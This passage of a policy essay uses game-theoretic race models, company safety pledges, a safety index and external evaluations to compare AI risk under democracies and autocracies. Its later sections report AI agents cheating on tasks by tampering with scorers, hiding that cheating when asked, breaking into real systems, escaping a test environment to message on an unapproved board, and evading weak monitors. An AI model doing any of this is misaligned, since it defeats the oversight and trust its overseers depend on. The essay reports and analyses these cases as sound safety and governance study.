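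Most of the danger in the main scenario comes from the labs' competition for the prize. If speed no longer affected who won, but the labs still ignored the harm to others, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If they counted all the harm but still competed for the prize, it would fall only to 33 percent. In the 25 percent scenario, ignoring the harm to others matters slightly more than the competition, when the effect of removing each is averaged over the two possible orders of removal.

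This matters for pluralism because a society can weaken the contest without reducing the number of labs. With three labs and κ half as large, the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent, slightly lower than with two labs and the original κ. κ might be lower if customers could easily switch to a later, better model. A common speed limit reduces the risk far more, but it has to bind every lab. If only one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. Requiring more safety research is also a weak substitute for a speed limit. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the labs would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent.

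All of this assumes that adding a lab does not in itself make the industry more dangerous. Three labs moving at a given speed create the same total hazard as two moving at that speed, so only the change in incentives matters. That is reasonable if the main danger is a flaw shared by all the labs. If each lab brings its own dangers, it is more realistic to assume that every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Gan's formula for this version gives hurdles of 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three labs, each lab may slow down a little, because its chance of the prize shrinks while the business it could lose stays as valuable. But total risk still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because the added danger outweighs the added caution.

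### Smaller shares and early releases

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so more firms means less for each. It finds that splitting the pool among more firms increases both the industry's total speed and the probability that AGI, once achieved, is catastrophic.

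They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, firms expect to gain from AGI even after allowing for the danger. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. If that is right, AI executives who publicly warn of the danger but keep building could be sincere.

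Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the resulting system more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the same cutoff. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make them safer, according to UChicago Harris, because they can fund safety research as well as speed. A government that rationed computing power in a market of two or three labs might therefore make them less careful. Nobody has established which side of the cutoff today's industry is on.

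According to the same model, restraint by one firm can also spread. If a company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, however, this is harder with more labs. Rivals follow a small slowdown by one lab only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as B, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times B with three labs and more than eight times B with four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up instead. One company's example may therefore influence rivals more in a race between two than in a race among four, though larger slowdowns can still have some effect.

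Choi and colleagues show how competition can bring forward a release even when waiting would reveal everything a firm needs to know. Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. It earns 1 if it is safe and costs the firm 9.5 in liability if it is not, so releasing it untested has an expected value of −0.05. Testing for one period would settle the question. But if the firm releases first, it keeps 80 percent of the later market instead of 50 percent whenever both firms' products turn out to be safe. With independent risks that happens 81 percent of the time, which makes being first worth about 0.24, provided that later profits count as much as earlier ones. The firm releases the untested product. (These numbers are invented to fit the model.)

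Similar technologies make this kind of early release more likely because a head start in the market pays off most when the rival's product is safe too. That happens more often when the two products share strengths and flaws. Fear of missing out can also push firms to release early. In some cases, both would wait if each expected the other to wait, but both release early if each expects the other to. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, firms first release too early, then become too reluctant to release because each hopes to learn from the other's experience, and finally both hold back, as a single owner of both products would.

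### When rivals hold back

A shared danger can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, but only once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which the firms generally keep level with safety knowledge once they have caught up with it and with each other. Which of the two lasts depends on the size of the disaster risk. Take one of their numerical examples, in which safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1:

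- **If the risk is below 0.5**, firms that start level with safety knowledge cannot keep pacing. Racing makes both of them richer faster than it endangers them.
- **If the risk is between 0.5 and 1**, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.
- **If the risk is above 1**, only pacing can last. A leader would rather give up some of its growth for a while than face the danger, even if its rival never slows.

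Risk here means the effective rate of disaster per unit of time when both firms race from the edge of what is safe. The cutoffs come from comparing this risk with the growth that racing brings. Firms that race get ahead of safety knowledge at a rate of 0.5. When both race, profits grow by 2 − 1 = 1 for each unit of extra capability, so the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full 2 per unit, so the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

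Faster safety research, more patient owners and visibility into rivals' progress all favour pacing. Firms often have internal models more advanced than anything they have released, and a firm that can race in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore survives only if firms deploy or reveal their progress soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information is dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and never react to one another, so information can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, but this threat deters racing only if firms can detect the acceleration. Letting firms react seems closer to a race that lasts for years, and it may give open societies an advantage if journalists, employees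 and outside evaluators make progress harder to conceal. But the model has only two firms, and with ten it would probably be harder to tell who had started to race and to respond in time.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two is the worst number of competitors. In the model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's odds of winning, but if any player crosses an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Everyone's risk therefore depends on the least restrained player. If the others were stricter than that player, they would reduce their odds of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally reckless.

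Adding players reduces recklessness because a small increase in power is less likely to beat many rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player regardless of their number. In Polborn's numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. If power strongly affects who wins, his formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. A single developer would have no rivals to beat and would take less risk. These are the safest stable outcomes for each number of players, but it is always possible that everyone will be as reckless as they can be. The result for larger numbers of players also holds only if no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

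Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which more firms make the race more dangerous, so the difference must come from the assumptions. One assumption that matters is how the dangers from different labs combine, which differs between his earlier model and Gan's. In Gan's model the dangers add up, which makes safety a summed good, and as the number of labs grows, each takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes. Polborn's earlier model treats safety as a weakest-link good. A player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the danger for all players, including itself, by the full amount, so it cannot treat its own contribution as negligible.

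However, Polborn's result depends on new players being no more reckless than the old ones. If the most eager of five players values the prize twice as highly as in his example, the chance of catastrophe is 48 percent, higher than with two of the original players. A larger group is more likely to include such a player. The models therefore give good grounds for thinking that a first rival makes a developer less careful, but much weaker grounds for thinking that each additional rival does.

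### From companies to states

In these models, a competitor counts the same whether it is in a democracy or an autocracy. A centralised national project would end the domestic race in either kind of country, but it would end the whole race only if no competitors remained abroad.

Suppose a country has three labs and a rival state has one. Merging the three leaves two competitors, and in Gan's scenario the chance of catastrophe falls from 81 to 53 percent, still far above the 6 percent for a single developer. If the rival state has two labs, the merger leaves three competitors, and the chance falls only from 81 to 75 percent. Applying the model to rival states stretches it, since Gan designed it for labs in one country that compete for a commercial prize. In Polborn's example, by contrast, going from four competitors to two would raise the chance of catastrophe from 35 to 42 percent.

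Merging companies into national projects might also make the remaining competitors more hostile to each other, because a state that loses to an enemy may fear for its independence, while a company that loses to a domestic competitor still operates under the same government and laws. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, five companies with a mutual enmity of 0.3 create a 33 percent risk of disaster, while two states with an enmity of 1 create a 50 percent risk.

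A foreign rival also limits how long a unified country can wait. In Gan's main scenario, a shared rule stretches the takeoff period to 69 months, more than four years longer than the race would last. If the labs could agree to delay by at most 12 months, perhaps because a foreign competitor was catching up, the best shared rule would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Two hostile states do not always have to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, a state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both governments fear losing control enough, each has a selfish reason to pause. If they fear it less than the other side's victory, they race, and racing is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may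 be willing to pause, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. In a fourth case, the leading state pauses and the weaker one uses the chance to overtake it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, gives a more optimistic result for the weaker state. It finds that when the two states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

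In Roussel and colleagues' model, the deciding factor is how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be, and political systems could differ in how they form that belief. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An elected government has more reason than an autocrat to respond to such opinions. But an autocrat who becomes convinced of the danger can order a pause without persuading a legislature, and one who dismisses the danger may meet no opposition.

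### What the models leave out

The models leave out what matters most for comparing political systems, which is what happens after a dangerous system appears. In terms of the four stages of a takeover, they explain why somebody might build or release such a system, then generally assume that a catastrophe harming everyone follows with some fixed probability. Harari's case for democracies rests largely on institutions that could lower that probability. Because the models don't include these institutions, they can show how much risk the institutions might have to reduce, but not that they would fail to reduce it.

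The models also leave out most of the rules under which developers compete. A licensing agency or court that could block a release would change developers' choices. Gan includes a common rule but does not explain how a government would enforce it, and a lab that secretly broke it would still gain an advantage. Choi and colleagues do include liability, and they calculate what share of the damage a firm should pay for. If an unsafe system would do harm worth 100 times the profit from a safe one, and a safe one would give consumers benefits worth four times that profit, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm. Paying for all of it would make the firm too cautious, because it receives only part of the benefit. Even when liability is set at the right level for a single owner, competition to be first can cause firms to release too early, and Choi and colleagues suggest that direct regulation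 may then be necessary. Liability also works only if a court can still enforce it after the harm, which is far from certain in a takeover.

A sole developer looks safe in these models because it understands the danger and is willing to wait. By Gan's figures, losing either quality could raise the chance of catastrophe from 6 percent to 33 percent, even with no rival. The patient developer treats a year's delay as reducing the eventual reward by about 3 percent. A ruler who was old, or who feared losing power, might treat it as reducing the reward by 28 percent, and would then stop slowing down once another month cut the hazard by less than 2.75 percent. A patient ruler who underestimated the danger by a factor of eleven, perhaps because his officials were afraid to tell him the truth, would make the same choice. Elected leaders can make both mistakes, and one with two years left in office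 may be in just as much of a hurry, but other people in a democracy have the standing to object.

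## How AI companies in the United States, Europe and China have kept their safety commitments

If rivalry makes developers less careful, as most models of an AI race predict, the effect should show in how companies treat their voluntary safety promises. Anthropic made the most influential of these in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so.

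Four American companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind loosened its safety framework in February 2025. OpenAI added a clause in April that lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backed away from pausing. One reviewer saw the same weakness at all the developers, which do not have to apply their policies strictly "when competitors do not apply similar practices".

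The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, although many people took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

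Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers is now only a recommendation. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

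Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it decided to go ahead with its models. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better at a comparable cost. By August it had revised the policy again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes, which include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

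One reviewer for the index blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks across the industry. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their changes about a year before version 3.0, so all three were more likely responding to the same competition. At Anthropic, at least, competition has so far weakened promises about future models but not existing safeguards.

### Whether one company should pause alone

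Anthropic's main defence is that it faces a collective-action problem, because the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. It argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, however, and longer laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became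 clearer, but the US federal government had put competitiveness first. Third, a single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards on its own. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would require the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

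The collective-action argument depends on what happens when a single company slows down. In Gan's model, where all labs are equally careful, a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But Anthropic's argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. If it is, pausing alone could reduce the risk much less, or not at all. However, every developer can believe that it is the more careful one, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

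Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but point out that a pause would also have sent a credible signal that could have pushed governments and other companies to act. Publishing a report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release will not do that. They think Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. If only regulation can solve the problem, they add, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They still came to view the change more favourably than at first, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would break. The index's panel, by contrast, wants each company to treat the promise to pause as binding whatever its competitors do.

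Competition weakened these promises, but it also spread them. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", and for a while it got one. Legislatures then wrote some of the promises into law. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois also requires independent audits. These laws apply to a company's rivals too, so they avoid the problem Anthropic describes, but requiring a company to publish a plan is much weaker than requiring it to stop.

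### Grades for nine companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas that matched their expertise. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads a government-backed AI safety institute in Beijing. They graded against fixed standards but decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades into points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them:

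| Company | Home country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

(Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

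The American companies average about 1.78 and the Chinese companies about 0.74, a gap of roughly one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is almost twice as large. One company in each region has a failing grade: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws in the world. But one company is a very small sample of Europe, and those laws also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models there.

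If releasing a dangerous system is a weakest-link risk, a country's least careful developer matters more than its average. By that measure the regions are close together, with lowest scores of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33. The American results also fit Varian's point that a larger group is likely to include a less careful member. China has a careless developer too, despite one-party rule. The risk also depends on how capable the careless company is. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, so its failing grade was probably less alarming than the same grade would be at OpenAI.

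No company did well on what the institute calls existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. Several reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that can improve itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

### Does the index reward disclosure?

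A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing could get the same grade as one that does no testing. The institute admits that it relies mostly on public information, cannot check what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety.

Some indicators also favour companies that take part in Western initiatives, for example by reporting to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to, or by signing the EU's code of practice. Companies also get credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's survey. Four of the American companies answered it, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did.

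We can test how much this matters by converting the letter grades in each area into points and averaging them by country:

| Area | Five US companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

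The American lead almost disappears in the last area, which grades companies on safety test results and the harm their products have done, rather than on plans and procedures. This is weak evidence that American companies are merely better at paperwork, because openness lowers their scores in this area instead of raising them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lost marks over lawsuits and jury findings about harm to users, and a Chinese company is probably less likely to face either. The area also includes topics such as watermarks and military contracts, which reveal little about whether a system would escape human oversight.

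A better check is to have somebody outside the companies run the same test on everyone's models. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or by crossing a boundary they should respect. Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are the rates for some of the 20 models:

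| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

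The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot in China and Nvidia in the United States were among those that cheated most, but the two worst results came from American companies. Results for Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a wider gap than any the test shows between the two countries.

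Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI do well on both the index and the cheating test, and xAI does badly on both, which is some evidence that the index measures more than disclosure. Google is the exception, with the third-best score in the index and the worst model in the test. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the margins of error are wide, and that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

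The ranking depends on which danger is tested. Another Gray Swan test measures whether attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting this. With 15 different attacks, the chance of success was 94.3 percent against an Nvidia model and 64.7 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

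In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Cheating on a task is far less serious than taking over a country, but Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behavior.

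### What Chinese law requires and what Chinese companies publish

Chinese companies publish few safety promises, but they must meet more legal requirements before launching a product. Rules issued since 2022 require them to file their algorithms with the state, assess the security of a service before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of where their training data came from. Their models must also refuse certain requests. In 2026 the government added rules for services that imitate human companions. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its turnover, and regulators can suspend its service or revoke its licence.

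Companies have little choice but to follow some of the technical standards, even though these are officially voluntary. For example, a national standard from 2025 sets out how to assess the security of a generative AI service. No law requires companies to follow it, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the compulsory rules.

None of this regulates takeover risk. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how to assess them. A draft in Shanghai offers some early guidance, and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 suggests that national standards may follow.

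China requires a check before release, but the check does not yet cover loss of control. American companies do study loss of control, though they mostly decide for themselves what to do about it. A compulsory check is valuable in principle because it prevents the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, a problem described by Bostrom and colleagues. If Chinese regulators extended the existing assessment to deception and escape, every company would have to pass those tests before launching a service in China. But if all companies used a single national method, a dangerous system that could pass at one company could probably pass at all of them.

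Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks or whistleblower policies. But reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for how it dealt with an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Z.ai described some of its measures for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. The reviewers criticized companies that leave existential safety to the government, calling this "complete passivity".

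That criticism may be too harsh. The institute itself suggests that Chinese companies make fewer promises partly because they deal with regulators in other ways, and that even a draft rule can lead them to change their practices early. It is unclear whether a company's promise or a regulator's draft rule is more reliable, and the American record since February 2025 makes company promises look weaker than they once did.

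### What outsiders have uncovered

The best evidence for pluralism in this period comes from people outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published several reviews of Anthropic in late 2026. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October and was based only on an internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

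METR then received much more access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Competition therefore gives each company a reason to hide what it knows, even though it also gives outsiders several companies to compare.

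The reviews were useful even before METR published them. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while preparing material for METR, staff found records that the search had missed. Those records contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

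Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed in its August report that it had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and was already using the stronger one heavily. It raised its rating of the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

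Hugging Face, a U.S. Senate subcommittee and METR's president did not need OpenAI's permission to speak publicly about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. By the end of September, the subcommittee was holding a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president discussed the attack (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

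### Pauses and calls for a slowdown

OpenAI has also paused training without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes the changes it made afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

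These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. They don't refute Anthropic's argument, which concerns pauses that could last many months while a company develops safeguards that don't exist yet. An eleven-day interruption does little harm to a leading company, and OpenAI had a specific fault to repair.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute observes that all of this support is conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

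Pressure then grew inside the companies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.

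In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and allow the government to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion is reasonable, since such rules can be easier for large companies to bear than for new ones. But the racing models also support a delay that binds everyone. In Gan's main scenario, a shared delay of 12 months removes only a little over a third of the risk. A single wait of two or three months would remove considerably less, though waits over several generations of models might add up.

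### What an autocracy would have done or disclosed

An autocracy could have ordered OpenAI's pauses and imposed them on every developer at once and for longer, which no American company can do. Chinese regulators already have the power to suspend a service. Democratic governments can also act quickly. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026. An autocracy's main advantage is therefore that a ruler who wants a stop can order one without having to defend it in court or before a legislature.

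It could also have arranged reviews like METR's. State inspectors could demand all of a company's records, and the company would have no right to veto their findings. They would have more access than METR, which sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. But their reviews would be less reliable if they found something their superiors did not want to hear, or if the state itself was running the project. METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's evidence because its staff do not work for Anthropic or for the government.

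The employees' letter is harder to imagine in an autocracy, because in it more than a thousand people publicly demanded that the state restrain their own industry. American companies also punish critics. The index's reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids disparaging the company, and mentioned complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. But an American who loses a job for raising a concern can still take that concern to a newspaper, a senator or a rival company. An autocratic government may be able to block all three.

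Chief executives in an autocracy might share Amodei and Altman's worries and raise them privately with officials. If the ruler listened, that could be more effective than publishing an essay. But outsiders could not know whether it had happened, so a foreign government deciding whether to slow its own companies would have less reason to believe that its rival was worried too.

Publicity did not stop four American companies from weakening their promises, and it has not led to a federal law requiring them to pause. It has been more effective at exposing faults that a company had missed or not yet disclosed. Because such faults are more likely to become public in pluralistic societies, it is hard to compare those societies with autocracies. Some of the index's reviewers noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others found too little evidence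 to judge. The lack of reports about Mistral is mildly reassuring because France has a free press. For the two Chinese companies, it could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was able to say so. In either case, a count of known failures would make the United States look more dangerous than China.

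## How markets and state hierarchies remove people from decisions

A developer may have little say over how much authority banks, hospitals, ministries and armies give its AI systems, even if it keeps all its safety promises. Their choices largely determine the second stage of a takeover, when a system gains authority or escapes human oversight. In a market, firms may drop human review one after another because it is slow and expensive. In a state hierarchy, somebody at the top can order the change everywhere at once. Both routes exist in both kinds of country, since democracies have ministries and armies that follow orders and China has private companies that compete. But markets and independent firms control more of life in most open societies than in most autocracies, where the state has more control.

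### How competition wears down human review

As machines take over more of a process, the remaining human steps account for a larger share of the time it takes. Suppose a job has ten steps, done one after another, each of which takes a person an hour and a machine almost no time. Automating the first step makes the job about 11 percent faster. Automating the ninth cuts the job from two hours to one, which doubles its speed. A firm therefore gains the most speed by removing the last few people, who are often the ones checking the work.

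*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. It quotes Anthropic's estimate that sessions with Claude models spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Eliminating that wait would make the sessions about five times as fast.

A firm that drops a human check on its decisions can charge less or deliver sooner, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers, even if they think the check was worthwhile. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly so far that they cannot compete. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace, which makes automation more attractive even before the machines improve.

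A good record also weakens oversight. Hendrycks (2023) predicts in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people will check AI systems carefully at first, then stop after months or years without needing to correct them. But even if a perfect reviewer checks 1,000 decisions and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. A misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would also produce a clean record.

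Meanwhile, the remaining reviewers get worse at their job. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds the same problem with AI agents. People who must approve one request after another stop paying attention (approval fatigue), and they tend to accept even wrong suggestions from a machine (automation bias). Over time they lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake, and newcomers may never acquire it. A firm can end up with a manager who has the formal authority to stop the system but cannot tell when to do so.

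### How much people still check

AI companies use AI agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so their figures show how far people can be removed from decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. It led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions go on to further review.

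People at these companies still set the overall direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start handing these decisions to AI soon, and consider this far more dangerous than automating the work itself.

Humans review only a tiny share of cases, which is more worrying because the monitors may not reliably pick out the worst ones. The monitors are AI systems too, and AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and hiding unwanted aims.

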